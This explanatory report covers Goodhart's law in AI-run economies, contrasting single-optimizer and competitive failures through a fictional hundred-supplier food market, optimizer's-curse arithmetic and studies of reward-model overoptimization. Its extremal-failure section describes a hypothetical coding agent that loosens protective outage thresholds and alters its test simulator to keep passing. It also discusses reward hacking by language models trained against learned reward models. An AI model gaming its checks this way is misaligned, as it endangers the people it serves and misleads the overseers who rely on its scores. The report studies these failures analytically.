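# Goodhart's Law in AI-Run Economies: Failures That Need Many Competitors and Failures of a Single Optimizer

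## Proxies, goals and the two sources of optimization pressure

Goodhart's law is the observation that when people turn a measure into a target, it tends to stop tracking what they wanted it to measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, credits the best-known wording to Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a discussion of university audits that a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure.

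The goal (G) is what the person or institution that set the measure wants. The proxy (M), or simply the measure, is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. In Braganza's examples, schools want knowledge and skills and use standardized test scores as the proxy, hospitals want healthy patients and use patient numbers and profit, and markets have well-being as their official purpose and use income and profit.

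People use proxies because they usually cannot act on the goal itself. They have to rank their options on a single scale, with limited time and money. A journal editor wants to know whether a finding will replicate before accepting the paper, but nobody knows yet, so the editor relies on what reviewers can see.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the breakdown, caused by optimizing a proxy, of the statistical relationship between that proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends." The relationship can weaken while the goal still improves somewhat.

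The word "intends" fits a regulator or a head teacher, but grocers don't have to intend that households eat well. Read strictly, the definition would mean that markets cannot show Goodhart effects, which would settle half the question of which failures need many competitors by wording alone. Braganza avoids this by positing a societal goal, meaning whatever a society has agreed that a competitive system should achieve. He grants that a critic may see such goals as mere public justification, but points out that Goodhart's law cannot even be stated without some goal. The definition of "goal" above similarly assigns the goal to whoever set the measure, whether or not the optimizers share it.

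### Four ways a measure can fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, first divided Goodhart effects into four variants. MIRI's *New paper*, a short announcement of his work with Manheim, illustrates each variant with a basketball example.

- Regressional failure happens because choosing on the proxy also means choosing for the error in the proxy. Height does help in basketball, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote stood only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well.
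- Extremal failure happens when optimization moves the world into a range where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11" (2.72 m), needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.
- Causal failure happens when somebody intervenes on the proxy, or on something linked to it, and the change does not carry through to the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that height goes with basketball skill and takes up basketball practice (in this example height is the goal and skill is the proxy).
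- Adversarial failure happens when another agent with a different goal exploits the fact that somebody is relying on the proxy. Players who hope to join the NBA, the top North American league, might just lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant warn that the variants often occur together, so a real case may belong under more than one heading.

Goodhart effects matter for AI mainly because of the amount of optimization pressure involved. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that the variants tend to appear in roughly this order as that power rises: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. AI systems that ran purchasing, pricing and production would pursue profit and output harder than human managers do, and fewer people would be checking the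 results. The remedy for any damage would depend on whether it came from one powerful system or from many competing ones. A developer can correct a system that pursues the wrong thing (misalignment), but correcting any single system does not remove a harm that arises from how several of them interact (structural risk).

### Selection and intervention

Selection means keeping the options that score high on the proxy without altering them, as when a university admits the applicants with the highest test scores. Intervention means acting on the world to change the proxy's value, as when a teacher drills those applicants in test technique or, more directly, changes their marks.

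In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, selection alone is enough to cause regressional and extremal failure. In their basic model, a regulator sets a cutoff and allows only those states of the world whose measure reaches it. Causal failure arises when the regulator intervenes in the system, because the old correlation between measure and goal applied to the system without that intervention. In a footnote, they also mention evolution, a form of selection with no regulator or cutoff, in which the survivors of one generation produce the likely candidates for the next.

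The distinction used here is easy to confuse with the one in *Selection vs Control*, a post by Abram Demski. The post contrasts a process that can try many options and output the best with a process that gets only one path through the world, such as a heat-seeking missile. Demski's distinction depends on whether the process can try again, whereas intervention in the sense used here means changing the thing that the proxy measures, which a process can do with one try or many.

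### One optimizer or many competitors

The other distinction is where the pressure on the proxy comes from. A single optimizer is one decision-maker, human or AI, that searches over actions and picks the one that scores highest on its proxy. In competitive selection, many actors try different things, and those that score high on a proxy survive, grow or get copied, whether or not anyone intends the result.

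Economists have long had the second idea. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens with a passage from Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that "realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success" and that the reasoning or motive behind the profits does not matter. A firm that picks a good location by luck survives just as well as one that calculated it. Alchian (1950) called this environmental adoption and first analyzed it without motivated behavior, which he then added back as imitation and trial and error.

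Competitive selection can put pressure on a proxy without anyone trying to game it. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that poor research methods spread because publication is a principal factor in scientific careers. Laboratories whose habits happen to yield more papers place more of their students in jobs, the students take the habits along, and the average method gets worse, even if no scientist cheats or thinks strategically. They support this argument with a computational model and a 60-year meta-analysis of the behavioral sciences, in which statistical power (the chance that a study detects a real effect) did not improve despite repeated demonstrations of the problem. Braganza describes the model as assuming that some practice which raises output at the expense of rigor is always available. That assumption is plausible for science, but the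 result depends heavily on it, and a market in which cutting corners loses customers might behave differently.

*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) applies Goodhart's law to biological evolution, with observable traits as the proxy for underlying genetic fitness. Nobody sets a measure or wants anything in evolution, so "goal" is at best a figure of speech. The case shows that the statistical part of the problem can exist even when no mind is involved.

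In practice the two sources of pressure mix. Braganza simulated a society of agents who compete on an imperfect proxy and also care, to some degree, about the shared goal. In each round the agents first decide how much effort to make. Then some of those with low proxy scores drop out, and copies of the winners, with slightly varied practices, replace them. Selection alone would have driven the population to practices aimed entirely at the proxy. The agents' concern for the goal limited that drift, but competition limited how far they could act on their concern. The simulation is not evidence about any actual industry, but its outcome differed from what either mechanism produced alone, which is a reason to be careful about claiming that "the market" or "the managers" caused a failure.

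*Optimisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes outcomes that something reaches by predicting how to get there (a hacker breaking into a system) from outcomes that selection produces (bacteria developing resistance to antibiotics). Its main warning is that people tend to infer a plan behind an outcome that selection produced, and may then look for a culprit who could decide to stop.

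The post draws its distinction slightly differently from this report. It counts gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which companies train AI models, as selection. In this report, a company that trains a model this way is still a single optimizer, because one decision-maker sets the measure and keeps the result. The distinction here depends on whether anyone can change the measure or stop the search on their own.

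### A hundred food suppliers

An invented example helps keep the two distinctions apart. One hundred automated suppliers, each run by an AI manager, provide all the food in a region. A public food authority wants households to be well fed. It cannot observe this from week to week, so it scores the managers on profit, reasoning that people buy food that feeds them. The goal is well-fed households and the proxy is profit.

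In arrangement A, one planner controls all the suppliers. It calculates the profit of each of 100 complete plans and adopts the one with the highest calculated profit. It never carries out the other 99.

In arrangement B, the suppliers are 100 separate firms, and each follows a different one of the same 100 plans. Nobody compares the plans. Firms with poor profits close, and the most profitable firm takes over their customers. By then, the firms have tried all 100 plans on real households.

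If each plan earns the same profit under arrangements A and B, the same plan wins in both and feeds people equally well or badly. Any difference in how well people end up eating must then come from something this assumption leaves out, such as meals people missed while bad plans ran, or firms that undercut, copy or deceive one another.

Both arrangements as described involve only selection, since no plan changes. But either can involve intervention too:

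| | Selection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Single optimizer (A) | The planner compares finished plans and adopts the most profitable | The planner rewrites a plan to raise its profit, for instance by shrinking the packets at the old price |
| Competitive selection (B) | Unprofitable firms close and the others carry on exactly as before | Managers shrink their packets to stay in business, and rivals copy them |

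All four combinations are possible, so we cannot infer whether anyone intervened from whether there were competitors, or the reverse. The lower right cell is a mixture, because each manager who shrinks a packet is a small single optimizer under pressure from the other managers.

Choosing a plan is selection, but carrying it out changes the world. One of the 100 plans may already call for small packets, and choosing it would then lead to an intervention that neither the planner nor any firm devised in response to the score.

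### What "needs many actors" can mean

People who say that a failure of this kind "needs" many actors may mean one of three things. The first is that the failure cannot occur without them, which a single clear case with one decision-maker, such as the planner in arrangement A, refutes. The second is that many actors can produce the failure, which can be shown by its arising in arrangement B, ideally with no manager intending it. The third is that many actors make the failure worse. This is harder to test because it requires a comparison in which only the number of independent actors changes, while the plans and the measure stay the same. The second claim can easily be true of a failure when the first is false.

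Adversarial failure by definition involves another agent, but it may not need many competitors. A single supplier that falsifies its accounts to fool the planner could be enough. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a powerful enough search can even turn up adversaries among its own candidate solutions.

Finally, a particular failure can need many competitors even when its variant of Goodhart's Law does not. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes "accidental steering", in which several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. In the paper's simplest model, each agent's push is too small to reach the threshold past which improving the measure harms the goal, but the combined pushes cross it. Suppose each of the 100 food firms moves a little farmland from staple crops to a more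 profitable snack crop. The shelves would stay full if only one firm did this, but all 100 together cause a shortage. This shortage needed many firms because none had enough land to cause it alone. Extremal failure in general does not need many firms, because the planner in arrangement A controls all the land and could cross the same threshold with one decision.

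## Regressional failure: selecting for luck along with merit

Regressional failure affects every imperfect measure, and Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided". They model the measure as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is a random error. The highest scores tend to come with favorable errors, so the goal tends to fall short of the score. In the food example, X covers everything that raises a supplier's profit without feeding anyone better, such as a cheap lease or a fire at a rival's warehouse.

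### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose that G and X are independent, that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that both average zero, so that a positive value means better than typical. The expected goal at a given score is then

E[G | M] = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(X))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. To see why, take the straight line that best predicts G from M. Its slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Since M is G plus an unrelated error, the covariance is just var(G), and the variance of M is var(G) + var(X). For normal distributions, this line gives exactly the expected value. When the two variances are equal there is a shortcut: G and X are interchangeable, so on average each accounts for half of any score.

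Suppose each of n options has its own G and X, all with variance 1, and we pick the option with the highest M. The standard deviation of M is √2, and the highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. For n = 100, the winner's M therefore averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55, and its G averages half of that.

| Number of options | Winner's score (M) | Winner's goal (G) | Best goal among the options |
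|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The last column is what somebody who could observe G directly would get.

As the field grows from 100 to 10,000, the gap between the winner's score and its goal value widens from 1.77 to 2.72. The winner's goal value also rises, so searching a larger field still helps. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, credits Garrabrant with observing that in the normal case, picking the top score remains the best strategy for getting a high goal value. In the field of 100, the chooser gets a goal value of 1.77 when 2.51 was available, and may also make bad decisions by believing the winner's score of 3.55.

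### One planner with 100 plans, or 100 firms with one each

If each food plan earns the same profit under the single planner (arrangement A) as among the 100 firms (arrangement B), the winning score averages 3.55 in both, and households get a plan whose goal value averages 1.77. Regressional failure can therefore occur without competitors, and it can also occur in a market where nobody intends it. Adding firms widens the gap between score and goal only because it adds options, so a planner who considers 10,000 plans will overrate its winner by more than a market of 100 firms will.

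The winner's curse is the version that occurs in auctions. In Arbital's example, an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus an unbiased error. No bidder tends to overbid, but the winner is probably someone who did. Smith and Winkler named the version with one chooser in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest illustration, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all truly worth zero, each with a standard error of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85, even though every estimate was unbiased.

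The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation. With true values one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. With true values three standard errors apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

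Luck therefore matters most when competitors are alike, and copying makes them more alike. Suppose the 100 food firms all imitate last year's best plan, and the variance of G across firms falls from 1 to 0.1 while the variance of X stays at 1. By the formula above, only about 9% of the next winner's lead will reflect how well it feeds people. The same problem arises without a market when a planner narrows the list to near-identical plans.

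### Discounting the winner

The planner can adjust for its error using Bayes' rule, which combines a score with prior knowledge about how good options of this kind usually are. For normal distributions, this gives exactly the formula above. A planner that knows the two variances halves the 3.55, expects 1.77, and on average gets what it expects. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of adjustment, calling it disciplined skepticism.

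Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner still picks the same plan. But the discount can change whether that plan is worth adopting. Suppose rolling it out across the region uses resources worth 2.5 units of the goal. A planner who believes the score expects a net gain of 1.05 and gets a net loss of 0.73, while a planner who discounts it keeps the existing arrangement.

The discount can also change the choice itself if some scores are noisier than others. In another of Arbital's examples, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that are off by about $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that are off by about $100. The highest estimate belongs to a bad action roughly nine times in ten. But a chooser might start from the belief that actions of this kind are worth about $0, give or take $20. An estimate of $96 with an error of $100 then shrinks to less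 than $4, while an estimate of $12 with an error of $2 barely changes, so the chooser picks a good action.

Firms survive on realized profit, as Alchian argued, and no step in the market discounts the part that came from luck. Individual participants can allow for luck, as when a bidder bids below its own estimate or a bank is wary of lending on the strength of one record year. But the lucky firm still has the money, and rivals who see its success may copy whatever it was doing.

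The planner does not always do better. A market repeats its trials every year, and if luck is redrawn each time, the errors average out. Over ten years, the variance of a firm's average luck falls from 1 to 0.1, and the goal accounts for 91% of the variance in firms' average scores, rather than 50%. This assumes that firms survive long enough for the average to matter, and averaging does not remove persistent errors, such as those caused by a cheap lease with 30 years to run. The planner may also make persistent errors, since repeating a profit calculation does not correct a faulty model of demand.

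Arbital points out that correcting with Bayes' rule also assumes a correct prior and correct estimates of the variances, and that a search over many options will tend to find the places where those are wrong.

Companies that test changes to their websites routinely face the optimizer's curse, because they often use the same experiment to choose a change and to estimate its effect. Mudd et al. (2025) propose a Bayesian correction that shrinks each estimate by an amount specific to the experiment. They note that the bias increases with the noise and the selection threshold, and decreases as the true effect gets larger.

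### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, provides a numerical example. Users type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score. The goal is to find out which models are better in general, and the score is the proxy.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena using data on 2 million comparisons. They found that the site let a few developers privately test many unreleased variants and publish only the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta (which was about to release Llama 4), 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

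To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Since the copies were identical, the whole 17-point gap was error. The researchers also submitted two slightly different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in quality.

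If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error of a score is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. A developer that submitted 27 copies of a model truly 15 points worse than a rival's could expect to finish ahead if the rival submitted only once. Singh and colleagues show the same reversal in a simulation, but they report the size of the effect inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

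This is weaker evidence about any particular company. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other developers' private variants, so they could not tell how much luck contributed to the published score of Meta or any other developer. Variants also differ in quality, so choosing among 27 of them selects for merit as well as luck. The paper discloses that several of the researchers, including both first authors, worked at Cohere, which competes with these developers on the same leaderboard.

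In this case, a single optimizer made the selection while competing with others. The error did not require competition, since a laboratory with no rivals would also overrate the best of its 27 variants. But competition gave developers a reason to publish the inflated score, and it turned a difference in the number of attempts into a difference in rank. The developer could have discounted the score because it knew how many variants it had tried, but readers of the leaderboard did not know this and could not. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that the site publish every submitted score and cap the number of variants, for example at three per developer at a time.

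They also found that training on the site's own data improves results on a test closely tied to it. This is closer to causal failure, because the training changes the model to suit the measure.

### When the error has heavy tails

The arithmetic so far assumes normal errors, which almost never take extreme values. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, extreme values are much more common. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal does not, an enormous score most likely comes from an ordinary option with an extreme error.

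*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes selection on a measure M = G + X, where the goal G and the error X are independent. With normal errors, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls toward zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. With a power-law error and a goal confined between 0 and 1, the expected goal at first rises with selection, then falls sharply and returns to the average of the whole field. If both follow power laws, M becomes an excellent guide to G among the top scorers when the error has the thinner tail, but the two become negatively correlated there when the error has the thicker tail.

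The correlation is negative even though the error is unrelated to the goal, because when a power-law error exceeds a large value, the average excess is proportional to that value. Suppose a good food plan and a bad one both have profits above a high cutoff. The bad plan needed a larger error to reach the cutoff, so on average its profit exceeds the cutoff by more. Among the plans above the cutoff, the worst ones therefore tend to have the highest profits.

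This means that someone who has already narrowed the field to a few very high scores would do better by not taking the highest. The winner still need not be worse than a plan drawn at random. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's bounded example, even the most extreme selection does no worse on average than not selecting at all.

How strict selection must be before this happens varies widely. For the bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that if M and G have a correlation of 0.9, it can be counterproductive to keep fewer than about the top 49% of options. Keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. In one of their examples where the goal also has a power-law tail, though a thinner one, the reversal appears only at about the top one in four million. A region with 100 food suppliers could not select that strictly, but an AI system searching through millions of plans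 might.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a single optimizer can have this problem too. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a company trains one model to predict human ratings and then adjusts a language model to score well on the predictions, usually with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. If the error in the predicted ratings is heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. The language model can behave as before nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an output whose predicted rating is far too high. If these outputs are rare and extreme enough, the average predicted rating can rise without limit while the penalty shrinks to almost zero, and the true quality may be no better than at the start.

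Kwa and colleagues also analyze selection by a cutoff, assuming the error is independent of the goal. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, raising the cutoff eventually brings the expected goal back to the average of all options. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no maximum, the expected goal rises without limit as the cutoff rises.

Kwa and colleagues then checked two openly available rating models. The scores looked close to normally distributed for text written by a language model, but one model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring outputs found only small gains. The researchers read this as evidence of light tails, but they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs.

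Selection can fail even when the error has light tails, if the error depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which G is normal with variance 1. When G lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The measure is unbiased at every level of G. But as the cutoff rises, the expected goal of the selected options goes to zero, because only mediocre options have errors large enough to lift them that high. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and goal also explains why optimizing hard against a learned rating model can reduce true quality, which is a case of extremal failure.

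Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between the goal and the error more systematically. If G and X are jointly normal with covariance c, the earlier factor becomes (var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(X) + 2c), which is the original formula when c is zero. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the factor is positive whatever the covariance, so the goal keeps rising with the score. They call this case benign because the goal still improves even though its correlation with the score vanishes at the top.

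The factor can turn negative if the error varies more than the goal and tends strongly to be high when the goal is low. This would happen if suppliers made most of their profit from practices that feed people badly. But then profit and nutrition would be negatively related across ordinary suppliers too, so the measure would have been bad before anyone selected on it, and the food authority could have learned this from a survey.

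They also give a more worrying example with heavy tails. The goal averages 1 and can't fall below zero, and large errors are more likely when the goal is low. As the cutoff rises, the expected goal of the selected options approaches zero, the worst possible value. In one version, options scoring above 20 have an expected goal of about 0.0025. A thinner error tail makes the expected goal fall faster here, so heavier tails are not always worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. This happens because the worst options have the thickest error tails.

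These results also weaken the planner's advantage. A planner who assumes normal errors will discount a score of 20 by the same proportion as a score of 2. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, the planner may need to ignore the score of 20 almost entirely.

### Competition and heavy tails

Competition would make regressional failure much more serious if it tended to produce heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give some reason to think it might. They cite work in finance suggesting that unstable, long-tailed fluctuations often accompany trades that move the market they respond to. More generally, they argue that feedback loops between an algorithm and its environment might cause heavy tails. They call part of this speculative, because their theorems assume that goal and error are independent, which is probably false in such settings.

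El-Mhamdi and Hoang's demonstration involves no competitors. One algorithm recommends content to one simulated user, whose stated preferences drift toward whatever the user has already seen. The designer underestimates this drift when testing candidate algorithms. Across 100,000 candidates, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate that scores highest on the measure gets 61,099 on it and only 986 on the goal. The best candidate on the goal gets 56,539 on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this simple example is not compelling evidence about practice, but it does suggest that feedback alone is enough to cause this kind of failure.

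Heavy tails can also arise in a more ordinary way, when luck compounds. If a lucky year brings a food supplier more customers, and a bigger supplier gains more from its next lucky year, then luck multiplies over time instead of adding up. Products of many random factors have much heavier tails than sums do. Markets in which firms reinvest their profits work somewhat like this. A planner who moved land and money each year to whichever suppliers had just done best would create the same effect, while a market in which firms could not grow would not. The effect seems to depend on whether past scores determine future resources. Under competition they often do, but none of these papers measures how the error between profit and well-being is distributed in a real market, so the size of the effect is unknown.

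## Extremal failure: pushing a measure past the range where it works

In extremal failure, the relationship between a measure and the goal changes when the measure is pushed to extremes. People learn how the measure tracks the goal from ordinary cases, but optimization then picks cases that are far from ordinary. Luck, by contrast, can mislead a chooser even when the relationship is the same at every score.

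### A wrong model or a different regime

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplified model of the goal, and the simplification does little harm in the range where somebody fitted it. They write

M = G(s) + G′(s)

where s is a state of the world and G′ is the part that the simplification gets wrong. Suppose profit overstates how well a food plan feeds people by 0.05 × M². Existing plans earn profits between 0 and 2, so the error never exceeds 0.2, and ordinary noise could easily hide it. The food authority concludes that profit is as good as nutrition. But the goal is really M − 0.05M², which peaks at 5 when profit is 10, returns to zero when profit is 20 and falls to −15 when profit is 30. A planner that can find a plan with a profit of 30 will adopt it.

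In a change of regime, the measure can be right up to some point and wrong beyond it:

G = M + x when M ≤ a
G = M + y when M > a

Here x and y are two different gaps between measure and goal, and a is the point where one replaces the other. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples about wind. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so damage at the top readings will be worse than one would expect from the readings. The relationship between wind speed and height also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer (the lowest part of the atmosphere), so someone who had learned it perfectly near the ground would still be wrong higher up.

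More careful fitting to ordinary cases could expose a slight curve like the one in the profit example, but no amount of data from below *a* shows what happens above it.

### A correlation with an edge

Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example in which a limit on what is possible causes the failure. M and G are normally distributed and correlated, but no option can lie outside a circle around the average. For illustration, suppose M and G each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and M² + G² is at most 25.

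| Score (M) | Expected goal without the limit | Expected goal with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 |

Almost no ordinary options lie near the edge, so a survey of them would show the correlation of 0.8 and no sign of trouble. Up to a score of about 3.7, a higher score means a higher expected goal. Past that, it means a lower one, because the points left inside the circle can't have a large G. A random search would need trillions of draws to reach a score of 4.9, but an optimizer that adjusts a plan step by step to raise its score might get there much sooner.

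Without the limit, this example shows only regressional failure, which a chooser can correct by discounting every score by the same proportion. The limit makes the ranking itself wrong, so a uniform discount does not help. Heavy-tailed errors can also put bad options at the top, but by luck that tends to disappear when somebody measures the same option again, whereas the option at the edge of the circle would score 4.9 every time.

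### Reward models: a single optimizer that goes too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3-generation models, so their numbers are dated, but later researchers have built on their experimental design.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the goal. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest as proxies.

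They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, which is pure selection. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the optimized model's distribution of answers with the original one. With d as its square root, the gold reward followed these curves:

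Best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)
Reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and the starting model scores zero. In best-of-n sampling, the gold reward therefore peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, beyond which the optimized model is worse than the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Under both methods, the proxy score kept climbing after the gold reward peaked.

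Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. A larger language model did not overoptimize more, although they tried only two sizes.

They attributed most of the β term, and so the decline, to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then produce answers far longer than any in the data. They attributed the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score to regressional failure. With normally distributed noise, regressional failure can slow the rise of the goal but cannot reverse it. They expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their set-up. They did not expect to capture adversarial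 failure, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy.

This division is an interpretation of two fitted constants, since the experiment did not switch any of the mechanisms on or off. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a commenter replied that some regressional failure separates cleanly but "the rest is a bit blurry". The gold model also stands in for people, so the experiment could not show failures that come from a gap between what human labelers choose and what they want.

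### How far the data reach

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimization depends on the data used to train the proxy. In their theory, the maximum gain from optimization grows with the square root of the allowed KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. The data give no reason to rate a response that appears in no comparison above or below average, so optimizing harder without more data eventually stops helping. The paper recommends raising the allowed divergence in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

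They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones. A plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest proxy (99.0% against 99.2%), so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Doubling a large number barely changes its logarithm, so collecting more data extends the useful range only slowly. They tested only methods that choose among or reweight existing answers, and left training the language model itself to future work.

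Researchers still disagree about the curve. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for the best possible gain and accepts the square-root law only as an upper bound. But it concludes that the result falls further short of the ideal as the proxy's error grows and the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a proof that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n.

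An actual training run can also reach the limit of what is possible. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studied legal reasoning models trained with a proxy that rewarded surface features of their answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Training had pushed the features to their limit, which here was the maximum answer length. This failure is milder than the one Gao and colleagues found, where the true reward declined. It is probably also partly causal, since training changed the features that the proxy scored.

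### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the goal a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Their model has one designer, one agent and one environment. The designer fixes the agent's reward, which depends only on outcomes, before the agent learns about the environment.

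They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V, which lies between the average results of the two. Their main theorem is that an agent can reach V only if the proxy contains at least

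D / p

bits of information about the true goal. D measures how rare good outcomes are. If arbitrary optimization achieves an average of only ε, a number close to zero, and its results vary little, then D is roughly V × log(1/ε). The other quantity, p, is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A small p raises the requirement because a designer who describes one safe outcome will probably find that it is out of reach, and so must describe many alternatives.

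The requirement depends heavily on these inputs. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the theorem requires about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive numbers by treating an outcome as the entire history of what the agent will observe. They suggest that describing one such history might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. For D to be that large, only something like one in 2 to the power of several trillion arbitrary histories could be acceptable.

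The theorem also assumes that the values of outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into categories whose members all have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would hardly help, but they assume that all the outcomes in a category are possible in exactly the same environments, which seems doubtful. "The power grid stays on" is much easier to bring about than any exact history of the grid, and if an agent can nearly always reach some broad good category, the requirement may be modest.

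If the conditions do hold, a single optimizer can cause a catastrophe. Their example is a coding agent that a utility company scores on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to do so much damage.

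### One hundred suppliers and one aquifer

Many actors can also cause extremal failure together. In the simplest of Manheim's models of accidental steering, group overoptimization, small pushes on a shared measure add up past a threshold. His second model, catastrophic threshold failure, gives every agent its own variable. Agent i controls xᵢ, and its measure is simply xᵢ. The goal depends on the total X of all these variables:

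G = c + X when X ≤ T
G = c − X when X > T

where c is a constant and T is the threshold. The agents may even want the same thing, but none of them can see the others' variables.

Suppose that each of the 100 food suppliers can draw up to 1 unit of water from a shared aquifer, which fails if the total exceeds 80, and set c to zero. At the limit, the outcome is 80. If all 100 suppliers draw their full unit, the outcome is −100. What happens depends on who decides and what they know:

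- One planner who does not know the limit sees output rise with every unit of water and draws all 100. The outcome is −100.
- One planner who knows the limit stops at 80, and the outcome is 80.
- One hundred suppliers who cannot see the total each draw 1 unit, which would be harmless if few others did the same. The outcome is −100.

Not knowing the limit is therefore enough to cause the failure under either arrangement. Having many suppliers adds a second cause. They can cross the limit even if every one of them knows that the aquifer fails above 80 units, because they don't know the total draw. If they also knew that there were exactly 100 of them, each could draw 0.8 units and the aquifer would survive.

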